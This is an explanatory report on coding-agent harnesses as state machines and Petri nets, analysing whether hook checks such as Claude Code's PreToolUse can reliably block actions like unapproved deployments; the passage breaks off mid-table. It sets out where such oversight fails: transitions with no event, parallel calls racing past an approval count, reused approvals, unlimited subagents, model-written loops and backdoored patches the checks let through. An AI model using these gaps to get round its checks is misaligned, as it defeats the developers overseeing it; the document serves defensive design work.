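# AI agent harnesses as state machines: can runtime checks be guaranteed to fire at every step?

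## The software loop around an AI agent, and the claim about checks

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can carry out a task instead of only answering a question. The model takes in text and produces text. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness or the scaffold, opens files, runs programs and sends messages. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the harness as the "software scaffold" that manages an agent's context, tools, prompts, state and control flow. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used harnesses for coding agents, which write and test software for developers.

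*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩, a model and a harness, and divides the harness into six parts. Three parts feed the model: one turns raw signals from the environment into readable observations, one selects what goes into the model's input, and one stores history and files. The other three are the control loop, the interface that turns the model's output into operations, and a layer that verifies and constrains what happens. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent. A stateless model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to supply the history each time.

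A harness is a program, so an engineer can read it line by line, which nobody can do with the model inside it. This makes the harness an attractive place to put checks. If the loop has only a limited number of places where anything can happen, an engineer can put a check at each one, and the check will run regardless of what the model writes.

### From text to tool call

A language model reads its input as a sequence of integers called tokens and produces more tokens, which software turns back into text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that this output is either the model's final response or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a named operation with given arguments. In Bolin's example, the request names the tool `shell`, and its arguments are the directory to run in and a command that prints the file README.md. The request also includes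 an identifier, which the harness later uses to match the output to the request.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the name and arguments of each tool call the model proposes, decides whether to allow it, runs it if allowed, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This cycle is called the agent loop. The simplest version is a few lines of code that run the tool and call the model again as long as the model's response ends in a tool call. The loop ends when a response ends for any other reason, such as a finished answer, a length limit or a refusal. The developer can also cap the number of rounds or the money spent.

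Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* describes an older format in which the model wrote a function's name and parameters between tags within its ordinary output. The model stopped generating at the closing tag. The developer's code then extracted the request from the text, ran the function and inserted the result between another pair of tags. Newer formats deliver the request as a separate block, so the code doesn't have to find it in the text, but the model still only requests the action and ordinary code still carries it out. As Guo and colleagues put it, "A proposal is not an executed action", and a check can run in the code between the two. For most tools, that code belongs to the developer. For a few, including web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and usually returns the output to the model before the developer's program receives anything.

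### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login bug in auth.ts and release the corrected version. The harness sends the model this request along with general instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to read auth.ts. The harness reads the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The model proposes an edit, and the harness writes the change to disk. Next the model proposes running the project's tests with `npm test`. The harness runs them, and they all pass. The model then proposes a command to deploy the new version, replacing the one customers are using. If the harness carries that out too, the model writes a short closing message with no tool call, and the loop ends.

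These steps differ in how much harm they can do. Reading auth.ts changes nothing. The edit and the deployment are consequential actions, which change something outside the model's own text. The test run may be one too, since it executes whatever code the project contains. The edit is easy to undo because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before changing it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, no such copy exists for actions on remote systems, such as databases and deployments. A check on the deployment therefore has to run before the deployment starts.

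Some vocabulary makes it possible to say exactly where. The control state is where the loop stands at a given moment: waiting for the model, deciding on a proposed call, running a tool. It leaves out the text of the conversation and the contents of auth.ts, which differ from run to run. A transition is a move from one control state to another, as when the harness accepts the proposed edit and goes from deciding to running. An event is a notice that the harness emits when a transition is about to happen or has happened. Claude Code has one event just before a tool runs, `PreToolUse`, and another just after it has run successfully, `PostToolUse`. The sequence of events in one run is its trace. If the harness emits an event before and after each tool call, the trace of the bug fix up to the deployment is:

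> before read, after read, before edit, after edit, before tests, after tests (all passed), before deployment

A hook is a place in the harness where outside code can attach to an event, and a check is the attached code, which inspects the event and may return a verdict. Product manuals often use "hook" for both. In Claude Code, the check is usually a small script. When the agent is about to run the tests, for example, the harness starts the script and passes it the event name, the tool name and the command `npm test`. The script returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. If the code is 0, the call goes on to the harness's normal permission rules. If it is 2, the harness does not run the tool, and the model receives the script's explanation instead of a result. Anthropic's guide to hooks uses such a script to keep the agent from editing sensitive files such as `.env`.

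A check fires when it runs on its event, and it binds when its refusal stops the transition. A check can fire without binding. For example, a check on the event after an edit fires, but it can't stop the edit because the file has already changed.

A check that protects a file needs to examine only one event, but other rules depend on earlier events. Suppose the developer's rule is that the agent may not deploy unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The same deployment command is acceptable after a passing test run and forbidden before one, so the check has to keep a record of earlier edits and test results. This makes it a monitor, a program that reads the trace and checks it against a rule. If the model proposes the deployment straight after an edit, the monitor finds no passing test after that edit in the trace and blocks the deployment. In Anthropic's experience, a model whose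 action is refused typically reports that it could not proceed or tries a different approach, which here would most obviously be to run the tests.

### Why people want checks outside the model

A model will follow a rule in its instructions most of the time, but it may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation or after a prompt injection, which is hostile text planted in material the agent reads. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) calls an instruction "the wrong tool" for anything that must never happen. A model can also take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation approaches the limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, which may omit early instructions. A check is code outside the conversation, so the summary does not affect it.

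Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) describe a working check of this sort in *YUL*. Coding agents often add software packages in outdated versions that they recall from training. YUL intercepts the agent's change to the project's package list before it reaches the disk, looks up the latest release of each package, and blocks the change if a version is out of date or the package does not exist. The model receives the correct version in the refusal and tries again. Claude Opus 5.5 first wrote an outdated version in 42 runs, and 39 of those ended with the latest release. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 52 of 54 such runs did. According to the paper, asking for the latest version in the prompt sometimes works but never guarantees it.

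The phrase "deterministic control" recurs in this literature. Anthropic applies it to hooks because they make certain actions always happen, whether or not the model would have chosen them. An earlier version of its guide went a little further, telling developers that moving a rule from the prompt into a hook turns a suggestion into code that "executes every time it is expected to run". Sharma and colleagues also use the phrase, adding that "hooks are not prompting". Microsoft's documentation for Visual Studio Code, its code editor, similarly describes hooks as a way to act without relying on the model to request the action.

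In Claude Code, events trigger every type of hook deterministically, but not every type produces a deterministic result. Anthropic lists five types, and in two of them a language model makes the judgment. Developers can predict that these two will run, but they cannot predict the result with the same confidence.

Vendors also do not promise that hooks are enough. OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the check before a tool call as a guardrail, not a complete enforcement boundary. Visual Studio Code's documentation warns that hooks do not replace enforced permissions or sandboxing (running the agent in an environment that restricts what it can reach).

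Research designs from the second half of 2026 come closer to the full idea because they treat the loop, or the task it is working on, as a state machine, with a fixed set of states and permitted moves between them. *Metis* (2026) models its agent loop this way and places permission and execution events at the boundary where a tool call takes effect. *Co-Sight Harness* (2026) declares four states (idle, processing, review and done) with five legal transitions, and runs hooks before and after execution. *StateM* (2026) puts control points at transitions and notes that they can prevent the agent from silently skipping a configured requirement but cannot detect one that nobody thought to include. Any guarantee of this kind covers only rules that a person has already written, and does not establish that they are the right rules.

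### The claim as six premises

The claim is that a given rule, such as the one about deployments, holds for everything the agent does, whatever text the model produces. This claim rests on six premises.

1. The loop's control has finitely many states and transitions. Without this, nobody can draw up a complete list of the places where a check belongs.
2. The harness emits an event at every transition that matters. A harness that announced edits and test runs but started deployments without an event would give the deployment check nothing to run on.
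3. The rule is of a kind that a check watching events can enforce. "No deployment before the tests pass" qualifies, but "the agent must eventually tell the developer what it changed" offers no moment at which a refusal would help.
4. Every consequential action passes through such a transition before it takes effect. If some actions bypass the loop, or happen in a subagent (a second agent loop that the first one starts to do part of its task) whose events never reach the check, then the rule governs only the remainder.
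5. The check always fires and its refusal always binds. When a check crashes, or the harness carries on despite a refusal, the deployment goes ahead just as it would have with no check installed.
6. The event describes the effect well enough to judge it. From the bare command `npm run deploy` a check may be unable to work out which version is about to go live, or on which server, and it may then approve the wrong one.

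The conclusion follows from the six premises. Suppose the model proposes an action that would break the rule. The action has to pass through a transition of the loop before it takes effect (premise 4), and the harness emits an event there (premise 2). The check fires on that event (premise 5). Because the event describes the effect adequately (premise 6) and a check can recognise a violation of the rule from the events so far (premise 3), the check refuses the action. The refusal is binding (premise 5), so the action does not happen. This argument does not depend on the model's capability, its goals or what it has read.

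Premise 1 helps establish premise 2 but is not itself a step in the chain. An engineer can go through a finite list of transitions and confirm that each one that matters has its event, but can only sample an open-ended list. Premise 4 is harder to confirm in this way, because an engineer cannot tell from a list of everything the loop does that nothing happens outside the loop. Designers of secure operating systems call premise 4 complete mediation. They require it of a reference monitor, which must run on every such action, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

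## The agent loop written as a finite state machine

A finite state machine consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of inputs, a start state, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of state and input. A machine that sorts sequences of inputs into allowed and forbidden ones also marks some of its states as accepting. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push. A coin unlocks it, a push on the unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again, and the other two combinations change nothing. With only four cases, an engineer can quickly check them all. The machine's only memory is its current state, so a visitor who inserts ten coins in a row still gets through only once.

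Premise 1 is that the control of an agent loop is a finite state machine. This seems impossible because the model's output is partly random and the text passing through the loop can take more forms than anyone could list.

### Where the randomness enters

*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) defines an agentic machine in a way that keeps the randomness out of the harness. The machine is a triple (S, p, h). Its parts are as follows, where C is the set of completions, the texts that the model can return.

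- S is the state space. A state s contains everything the harness holds at the moment it is about to call the model, including the whole conversation.
- p is the prompt function. It turns the state s into the prompt p(s) that the harness sends to the model.
- h is the harness function, h: S × C → S ∪ {1, ↑}. It takes the state and the model's completion and gives the next state. The outcome 1 means that the run halts, and ↑ means that the harness computes forever without reaching another model call.

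One step of the machine covers exactly one model call. The harness sends p(s), the model draws a completion c from a probability distribution over C, and the harness moves to h(s, c). Only the draw is random. For a given state and completion, h always yields the same next state, and h includes the code that parses the completion and rejects it if it is malformed. In the bug fix, the model may not propose `npm test` after the edit, but if it does, h determines what happens to the proposal.

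The harness function h also runs the tools, and the result of a test run or a deployment depends on files and servers that the harness does not control. To keep h deterministic, we must either count those files and servers as part of the state or treat each tool result as an input, like the completion. The second option is better for analyzing checks, because a check has to work whatever the model or a tool returns.

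The remaining problem is that S is too large to list in full. A conversation of 200,000 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^1,000,000 different forms, not counting the files on disk, so a usable list of transitions has to leave the text out.

### Six states and ten transitions

Leaving out the text means grouping all states in which the code is at the same point. In O'Connor's machine, every state in S is a moment just before a model call, so this grouping collapses the whole space into one control state. That is too coarse, because the places where a check could run are inside h, between one model call and the next, and a useful machine has to show them separately.

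Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built the benchmark *Agents' Last Exam*, describe a loop shared by the harnesses Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. In addition to the usual model call, decision and tool run, the loop has a step that builds the model's input and one that handles conversations too long for the context window, the model's input limit. Building the input is a short computation just before the model call, so the two can share a state. The other three steps get a state each. Adding one state for the pause between the user's requests and one for the end of the session makes six.

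| State | What the harness is doing |
|---|---|
| READY | Waiting for the user's next prompt |
| MODEL | Calling the model and waiting for its response |
| GATE | Deciding on a tool call that the model has proposed |
| TOOL | Running the tool |
| COMPACT | Replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary |
| ENDED | Nothing, because the session is over |

Ten transitions connect these states.

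| Transition | From | To | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | READY | MODEL | The user submits a prompt |
| t2 | MODEL | GATE | The model proposes a tool call |
| t3 | GATE | TOOL | The harness allows the call |
| t4 | GATE | MODEL | The harness refuses the call and tells the model |
| t5 | TOOL | MODEL | The tool returns a result or an error |
| t6 | MODEL | READY | The model responds without a tool call, which ends the turn |
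| t7 | MODEL | COMPACT | The conversation has nearly filled the context window |
| t8 | COMPACT | MODEL | The summary is ready |
| t9 | READY | ENDED | The user exits |
| t10 | MODEL | READY | The model service fails to respond |

The bug fix runs through the table like this:

> t1, then t2 t3 t5 (read auth.ts), t2 t3 t5 (edit), t2 t3 t5 (tests), t2 t3 t5 (deployment), then t6, t9

That makes 15 transitions and five model calls, and the fifth call produces the closing message. A refused deployment would appear as t2 t4, which returns the loop to MODEL.

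With a short list of transitions, an engineer can prove properties of sessions of any length. The only transition into TOOL is t3, which starts in GATE, so every tool run in every possible session directly follows a decision. Checking this requires reading only ten rows. Six states allow 36 ordered pairs, counting moves from a state to itself. The ten transitions use nine of these pairs, because t6 and t10 connect the same two states. The harness must not make the other 27 moves, and the one to look for when reading code is a move from MODEL straight to TOOL.

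The table describes a simple harness, and real ones differ in their details. If the user can interrupt a running tool, the machine needs an eleventh transition, from TOOL to READY. Each such change adds only a row or two, so the list stays finite.

### Recovering the machine from source code

Few harnesses contain a table like this. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding-agent harnesses, each fixed at one version, and gives a file and line number for every claim. Seven are built mainly around a sequential loop like the one above, in which the model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next. They are SWE-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, mini-swe-agent, Cline and OpenCode. The other six range from Agentless, a fixed pipeline of ten stages with no feedback between them, to Moatless Tools, which explores a tree of possible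 solutions and scores each branch.

Eleven of the 13 combine several kinds of loop, and some of the combinations need rows that the table lacks. In Aider, the user chooses the files and the model cannot call tools. After each edit, Aider's own code runs the tests and calls the model again if they fail, so a program runs without the model proposing it. DARS-Agent also searches a tree of alternatives. To return to an earlier branch point, it resets its environment and repeats every action from the start of the tree, without the model proposing them again. Both harnesses still have finitely many control states, but an engineer who assumed the ten transitions above would miss some of the points at which they run something.

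Harnesses also differ in how they handle a full context. mini-swe-agent has no COMPACT state and crashes when the conversation no longer fits. Cline lets the model request a summary through a tool call, which adds a second way into COMPACT. Gemini CLI makes an extra model call after each summary to look for lost information. The decision in GATE can also depend on a model's output, which is another input from outside the harness's deterministic code. In Codex CLI, a second model called Guardian can rate the risk of a tool call from 0 to 100, and the harness blocks calls that score above 80.

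Rombaut lists seven harnesses that run their loop as a plain `while` loop. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) compares two of them, Codex CLI and OpenCode, with Ark, a 1,471-line harness that Valente built for teaching and research. By Rombaut's criteria, all three have the same control architecture, a sequential `while` loop in which the model chooses the next tool, although Ark's is strictly a `for` loop with a maximum number of rounds. Ark's 18-line loop asks the model for the next tool request, finishes if the request is `finish`, and otherwise runs the tool and stores the result.

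Even these 18 lines do not show the whole machine. They show no GATE because the code that keeps Ark's tools inside a temporary copy of the project is in the tools themselves, and the user's approval applies only to the final set of changes. Another branch is inside the function that fetches the next request. If the model's response is malformed, Ark asks once more, and if the second response is also malformed, it ends the run. Similarly, mini-swe-agent raises exceptions when the task is complete, a limit has run out or a response is malformed. These exceptions jump out of the loop to a handler elsewhere in the program, so someone who read only the body of the loop would miss those transitions.

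An engineer therefore usually has to recover the state machine from the code by following every function call and exception until every transition is explained. This is feasible for Ark but laborious for Codex CLI, whose loop has two levels that pass messages to each other. Outsiders cannot do this for Claude Code because Anthropic distributes it as a compiled program without a published source repository, which is also why Rombaut left it out. Its users have to rely on the documentation to understand the loop.

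### Harnesses that declare their states

Prometheus is the exception among Rombaut's 13. Its developers wrote the control flow as a graph of named nodes and permitted edges, which a software framework compiles and runs. The framework can display the graph, save the current position in it and resume from there. Prometheus also gives the model different tools at different nodes. The node that edits files has five file tools, while the node that verifies a fix can only run a command. A declared state can therefore limit what the model can propose, before any check has to reject it.

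*UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that spreads one request over several computers and phones. Its central agent splits the request into a graph of subtasks and has four declared states. In START it builds the graph, in CONTINUE it watches progress and revises the graph as results arrive, in FINISH it reports the results, and in FAIL it stops after an error that the system cannot repair. The model chooses the next state in its output. The declaration limits the model to a known set of moves, but a rule about when it may choose FINISH would need a separate check.

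*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) defines a state machine for an agent that runs engineering simulations, such as calculating the stress in a loaded part. The agent carries out a plan one step at a time. In GENERATION it writes and runs a script on a temporary copy of the simulation, in VERIFICATION it tests the result, and in REFINEMENT it repairs a failed attempt before verifying again. In ASK_HUMAN it consults the engineer, and in EXCEPTION it pauses after a fault in the agent itself. A step becomes part of the real simulation only after it passes verification. MarkovSim passed 16 of 18 benchmark runs. The harness rebuilds the model's context when the agent moves between plan steps, which kept the context within bounds however long the run became.

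Each of MarkovSim's states contains an ordinary agent loop, and the model determines how many times it repeats. The agent's full control position is therefore a declared state plus a position in the inner loop. With five declared states and the six inner-loop states in the table, there are 30 such pairs. Checks placed only at declared transitions would run when a simulation step moves from generation to verification, but not on the individual tool calls within either state. MarkovSim limits the damage by working on a temporary copy until a step passes. An agent that deploys software has no such copy, so its checks have to be in the inner loop.

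### Counting approvals

Some rules require more memory than a finite state machine has. Suppose the developer's company requires a separate human approval for each deployment. At every point, the number of deployments so far must never exceed the number of approvals so far. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, prove that this kind of rule is not regular, which means that no finite state machine accepts exactly the sequences that obey it.

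The proof needs only the fact that if two sequences leave a machine in the same state, the machine accepts the same continuations after both. Here aⁿ means n approvals in a row, and dⁿ means n deployments in a row. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that some machine with k states accepts exactly the right sequences.

1. Feed the machine the k + 1 sequences a⁰, a¹, a² and so on up to aᵏ, restarting it each time. It has only k states, so two of these sequences, aᵐ and aⁿ with m smaller than n, must leave it in the same state.
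2. Now add n deployments to each. The rule allows aⁿdⁿ, which has an approval for every deployment. It forbids aᵐdⁿ, which has too few.
3. The machine was in the same state before the deployments and received the same inputs afterwards, so it ends in the same state both times and gives both sequences the same verdict. One of the verdicts is wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

The turnstile is a small example of the same limit. It is in the same state after one coin as after ten, and adding states would let it count higher, but only up to a fixed number.

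Capping the number of unspent approvals removes the difficulty. If the harness stores at most ten, the count can take eleven values (0 to 10), which combine with the six control states to give 6 × 11 = 66 states. If another approval arrives while ten are unspent, the harness has to reject or discard one. In practice, a programmer would keep the count in a variable rather than write out all 66 states.

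The proof also weakens premise 1 less than it may appear to, because it concerns the memory a rule requires and leaves the loop unchanged. A deployment still passes from GATE to TOOL by t3, however many approvals there have been. The engineer can put the check in the same place as before, but the check has to store a number, which the simplest checks don't.

### Tool calls that run in parallel

The table follows one tool call at a time, but a harness may run several at once. Suppose each call goes through three steps: the check approves the call, the tool starts, and the tool finishes. A single call can be at four positions, from no steps completed to all three. Three calls have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint positions, and their nine steps can occur in 9! / (3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 different orders. Ten calls have 1,048,576 positions and more than 4 × 10²⁴ orders. Computer scientists call this growth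 state explosion. The number of positions is still finite, so premise 1 still holds, strictly speaking, but the list is too long for a person to read in practice.

The order of the steps can determine whether a rule holds. Suppose one approval remains and the model proposes two deployments at once. If the check allows the first deployment and deducts the approval before it considers the second, it refuses the second. If both checks read the count before either deducts from it, both deployments go ahead and the rule is broken, even though both checks ran and were correct for the count they read. Gu and Zhu therefore require the program that enforces the rules to process requests one at a time, so that it checks and records each action against the same count.

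UFO³ faces the same problem when one part of the system hands out subtasks while the central agent is revising the graph they come from. Zhang and colleagues use a lock. When a subtask finishes or fails, the system stops assigning new ones, lets the agent make its revisions, merges in any results that have arrived meanwhile, and then resumes. Three conditions must hold throughout:

- Each subtask has at most one device working on it.
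- The graph contains no circular dependencies.
- The agent may alter only subtasks that have not yet started.

The designers specified the protocol in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems precisely enough for a program to examine their possible orders of events. Subtasks that are already running continue during a revision, so the lock adds little delay. A harness could treat GATE the same way, running tools in parallel but making decisions one at a time. This would rule out only those of the 1,680 orders in which two decisions overlap.

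### Subagents

When an agent starts a subagent, a second copy of the loop begins in READY while the first waits in TOOL. The subagent may start its own subagent, so the harness must record where each waiting loop should resume. If nesting has no limit, a fixed number of states can't hold this information. The harness needs a stack, which stores an entry for each new level and removes the most recent entry first. In automata theory, a finite state machine with a stack is called a pushdown automaton, and it can perform computations that no finite state machine can.

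Limiting how deeply subagents can be nested makes the machine finite again. If every parent waits until its subagent has finished, only the innermost loop changes state. With up to three levels of subagents below the main agent, the machine then has at most 4 × 6 = 24 positions.

Five of the harnesses that Rombaut studied can start subagents explicitly. Codex CLI has a configurable maximum depth and removes the tools for starting subagents once a subagent reaches it, so the model cannot go deeper. It also has separate tools for starting a subagent, sending it messages and collecting its results, so a parent can keep working while a subagent runs. Four loops that move independently, with six states each, have 6⁴ = 1,296 joint states. If a parent can start any number of subagents side by side, the number of joint states has no upper bound even at a depth of one. The whole system is therefore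 a finite state machine only if the number of loops open at once is also limited.

An agent's code can grow the call stack even when its control flow doesn't need a stack. In Cline, for example, a function calls itself to start each round of the loop, so the stack grows with every tool call. Rombaut classes this recursion as equivalent to an ordinary loop.

### Control that the model writes itself

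In all the cases so far, people wrote the loop. O'Connor's paper takes up the case in which the model writes it. Under self-programmed execution, the model's completion is a program, and that program determines what happens until the next model call, what the next prompt will contain, and whether there will be a next call at all. The harness keeps a single rule:

> self-call(prefix) := eval(complete(prefix))

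It sends text to the model, lets the model complete it, and runs the completed text as a program. Recursive language models, an earlier design, let the model write code that starts subagents, but the harness still controls the move from each of the main agent's turns to the next.

In an ordinary harness, the model chooses from a fixed set of next states. O'Connor defines an SPE state as one from which the model, by its choice of completion, can reach a copy of any state of the same machine. The paper then proves that "call the model and run its answer" is such a state. Every state in this machine is a program about to call the model, so the model can reach any state by writing out that state's program as its completion, which the harness then runs. A corollary extends the result to every agentic machine that a computer can run, so the model could install any such machine's loop from this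 one starting state.

Premise 1 therefore does not hold for the loop that the model writes. Nobody can list its control states in advance, because a new completion may add more.

However, the premise still holds one level lower, because people wrote the runtime, the external program that executes what the model writes. O'Connor's version is a programming language called SPELL. Most of a SPELL program can only compute, and trying to read a file or call the model from there produces an error. Only the last expression of the program can use functions with outside effects, and the user chooses which groups of these functions to supply, for example allowing it to read files but not write them. An engineer could attach a check to each function with an outside effect. The check would run however the model arranged its calls, provided that every such function had one.

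The models that O'Connor tested mostly rebuilt the familiar loop, calling themselves once per round, although they were free to do otherwise. On some tasks, their results were close to those of a conventional harness. On the 80 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 1.1, GPT-5.4 at high effort solved 40 through SPELL and 43 through Codex CLI. None of the models had been trained in the language. In a separate test that required models to coordinate several copies of themselves at once, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 22. The models therefore seem to write ordinary loops more out of habit than because they can't write anything else. Training could change that habit, so a guarantee that checks will run at every step should not depend on it.

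### Petri nets

Engineers usually handle counting and concurrency with a Petri net. Its state is the number of tokens in each of several places, whereas a finite state machine is in one state at a time. Gu and Zhu call the tokens marks to avoid confusion with language model tokens.

A Petri net has four components, N = (P, T, Pre, Post). P is a finite set of places and T a finite set of transitions. For each place p and transition t, Pre(p, t) is the number of marks that t takes out of p, and Post(p, t) is the number that it puts in. A marking M gives the number of marks in every place. A transition is enabled if each place holds at least as many marks as the transition takes from it. When it fires, the new marking is

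> M′(p) = M(p) − Pre(p, t) + Post(p, t) for every place p.

The six-state table is already a small Petri net. It has six places and a single mark, and each of the ten transitions moves the mark from one place to another. Adding a seventh place for unspent approvals and splitting t3 in two lets the net enforce the approval rule. Each human approval puts a mark in the seventh place. One half of t3 handles deployments and the other handles all other calls. The deployment transition takes one mark from GATE and one from the seventh place. If the seventh place is empty, the transition is not enabled and the deployment cannot go ahead.

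After any run, the number of marks in the seventh place equals the initial number plus the approvals minus the deployments. This number cannot fall below zero, so if the place starts empty, deployments can never outnumber approvals. This holds for any number of approvals, and nobody has to list the states. Gu and Zhu call such a place a monitor place. This result is consistent with the proof about finite machines, because a place without an upper limit gives the net infinitely many markings.

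The designer also has to choose whether a transition consumes a mark or only tests for it. If the transition takes the mark and puts it straight back, a single approval authorises any number of deployments. A program that stores an approval as a yes-or-no flag has the same problem, because an agent can reuse the old approval. If the transition consumes the mark, each deployment needs a new approval. In Gu and Zhu's design, a mark can also carry data, such as a digital fingerprint of the version that the human approved, so that an approval for one version cannot authorise the release of another.

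A Petri net represents parallel calls more compactly than a state machine, because each extra call adds a fixed number of places and transitions to the net but multiplies the number of states in the machine. If each call has four possible positions, three calls need 12 places and nine transitions in a net, compared with 64 joint states in a machine. Ten calls need 40 places and 30 transitions, compared with more than a million states.

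State explosion returns whenever an analysis has to examine every reachable marking. A net is bounded if there is a limit to how many marks each place can ever hold, which is true exactly when the net has finitely many reachable markings. A bounded net is therefore a compact form of a finite state machine. Gu and Zhu assume boundedness when they compute in advance which moves a harness should refuse, because they go through the reachable markings one by one. They warn that if marks carry data, writing the net out in full can make it exponentially larger, and its reachable markings can be exponentially more numerous again. A monitor place does not depend on that computation, so it still needs little computation for rules that compare counts.

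### What the table keeps and what it leaves out

The table omits the text and keeps the order of the control moves. It also omits the reasons for each move, so it allows more sessions than the real harness can produce. From GATE, for example, it always allows both t3 and t4, although the code allows only one of them for a given call. The table can still be used to prove prohibitions, because every real session is one of its paths, and if no path breaks a rule, no real session does. It cannot be used to prove a promise that the loop eventually stops, because it allows t2 and t4 to alternate forever, with the model proposing a call and the harness refusing it each time. Ark's loop would stop after its maximum number of rounds, but that limit is a count, which the table does not contain.

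The table also omits what each tool call does. Reading auth.ts and releasing a new version to customers both appear as t2 t3 t5. To check the rule that no deployment may happen before the tests have passed, the machine must at least record whether the tests have passed since the last edit. This doubles the number of states from six to twelve, and the rows have to distinguish edits, test runs and deployments from other calls. Each further distinction a rule requires enlarges the machine again.

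However detailed the state machine is, it leaves out much of the content the agent handles. Gu and Zhu's nets represent an email only by its category, not its full text, and a separate program has to judge a call's arguments. They note that a permitted action may carry a patch with a hidden backdoor, which the net would let through.

The argument for prohibitions also requires the table to have a row for every move the harness can actually make. If an engineer drew up the six-state table for Aider, the proof that all tool runs pass through GATE would look just as convincing but would be false, because Aider's automatic test runs reach TOOL by a path that isn't in the table.

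## The events that coding agents expose to hooks

The table of transitions shows where checks belong, but premise 2 also requires the harness to emit an event at each transition that matters. The vendor decides which events exist, so a developer who needs a check at a transition with no event has to change the harness or omit the check.

Anthropic's Claude Code hooks reference of November 25, 2026, describes 33 events, from `SessionStart`, when a session begins, to `WorktreeRemove`, when the harness cleans up a separate working copy of the project. Anyone writing a check needs to know when each event occurs and what a check can do then.

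### When events occur and what a check can do

Anthropic sorts seven of the events by how often they occur. `SessionStart` and `SessionEnd` occur per session. `UserPromptSubmit`, `Stop` and `StopFailure` occur per turn, which runs from the user's prompt until the agent hands control back. `PreToolUse` and `PostToolUse` occur per tool call. The other 26 fit the same scheme if we add a group for events that can occur at any time, such as a change to a settings file.

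A check can have up to four powers at an event:

- Block: a refusal stops whatever the event announces.
- Rewrite: the check replaces some data, such as the arguments of a tool call or the result that the model will read.
- Add context: the check inserts text for the model to read.
- Observe: the check can record the event or alert someone, but it cannot influence the conversation.

Many events give a check several of these powers. The table lists each event under the strongest one, with blocking as the strongest and observing as the weakest.

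| When | Block | Rewrite | Add context | Observe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session (3) | – | – | `SessionStart` | `Setup`, `SessionEnd` |
| Per turn (8) | `UserPromptSubmit`, `UserPromptExpansion`, `PreCompact`, `Stop`, `TeammateIdle` | `MessageDisplay` | – | `PostCompact`, `StopFailure` |
| Per tool call (12) | `PreToolUse`, `PermissionRequest`, `PostToolBatch`, `SubagentStop`, `TaskCreated`, `TaskCompleted`, `Elicitation`, `ElicitationResult` | `PostToolUse` | `PermissionDenied`, `PostToolUseFailure`, `SubagentStart` | – |
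| Independent of the loop (10) | `ConfigChange`, `PreModelSwitch`, `WorktreeCreate`, `WorktreeRemove` | – | `DirectoryAdded`, `PostModelSwitch` | `CwdChanged`, `FileChanged`, `InstructionsLoaded`, `Notification` |

A check can block at 17 of the events and can only observe at eight. Some of the placements are debatable. For example, `SubagentStop` marks the end of a subagent's turn, but it happens during one of the main agent's tool calls. `CwdChanged` follows a shell command that changes the directory, yet Anthropic's lifecycle diagram puts it outside the loop.

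At the session event `SessionStart`, a check can show the model which version of the project it is working on but cannot prevent the session from starting. `Setup` occurs only when a developer launches the harness with a special option, typically to install software that the project needs.

Among the turn events, `UserPromptSubmit` lets a check reject a prompt that contains a password before the model receives it. The check cannot remove the password and send the rest, because this event allows blocking and adding text but not rewriting. A `MessageDisplay` check cannot block a message, but it can replace the model's words on the screen, for instance to hide a secret key. The stored conversation keeps the original.

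Two of the tool-call events concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which outside programs, called MCP servers, offer tools to an agent. `Elicitation` occurs when a server requests information from the user during a task, and a check can answer for the user or decline. `ElicitationResult` occurs after the user answers, and a check can alter or withhold the answer before the server receives it.

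The fourth group covers changes to the agent's environment. At `ConfigChange`, a check can stop the running session from applying new settings, although the settings file has already changed. But the harness applies an organization's centrally managed settings whatever the check returns.

### What blocking achieves

Blocking often does something other than prevent an action. At `Stop`, `SubagentStop` and `TeammateIdle`, a block keeps the agent working when it would otherwise finish. A developer can use a block at `Stop` to make the agent run the tests, for example. At `TaskCompleted`, a block keeps an item open on the agent's to-do list. `PostToolBatch` occurs after the harness has run all the tool calls in one model response, so a block there prevents the next model call but does not undo the effects of those tools.

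Only `PreToolUse` and `PermissionRequest` let a check stop a tool call that the model has proposed. `PermissionRequest` occurs when the harness is about to ask the user for permission, or when it would otherwise refuse automatically because it has no way to ask. If the developer's settings already allow `npm run deploy`, `PermissionRequest` does not occur for that command. `PreToolUse` occurs whether or not the call needs permission.

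So only one of the 33 events, `PreToolUse`, can enforce the rule about deployments. The monitor also needs events after tool calls, but only to learn whether the tests have passed. The total number of events is therefore a poor measure of how well a harness supports a particular rule.

### Events on the ten transitions

The state table from the previous section allows a more direct test of premise 2. Claude Code's events correspond to the table's ten transitions as follows.

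| Transition | Events | Can a check block? |
|---|---|---|
| t1: the user submits a prompt | `UserPromptSubmit`, `UserPromptExpansion` | Yes |
| t2: the model proposes a tool call | None | No |
| t3: the harness allows the call | `PreToolUse` and sometimes `PermissionRequest`, both beforehand | Yes |
| t4: the harness refuses the call | `PermissionDenied`, in one mode only | No |
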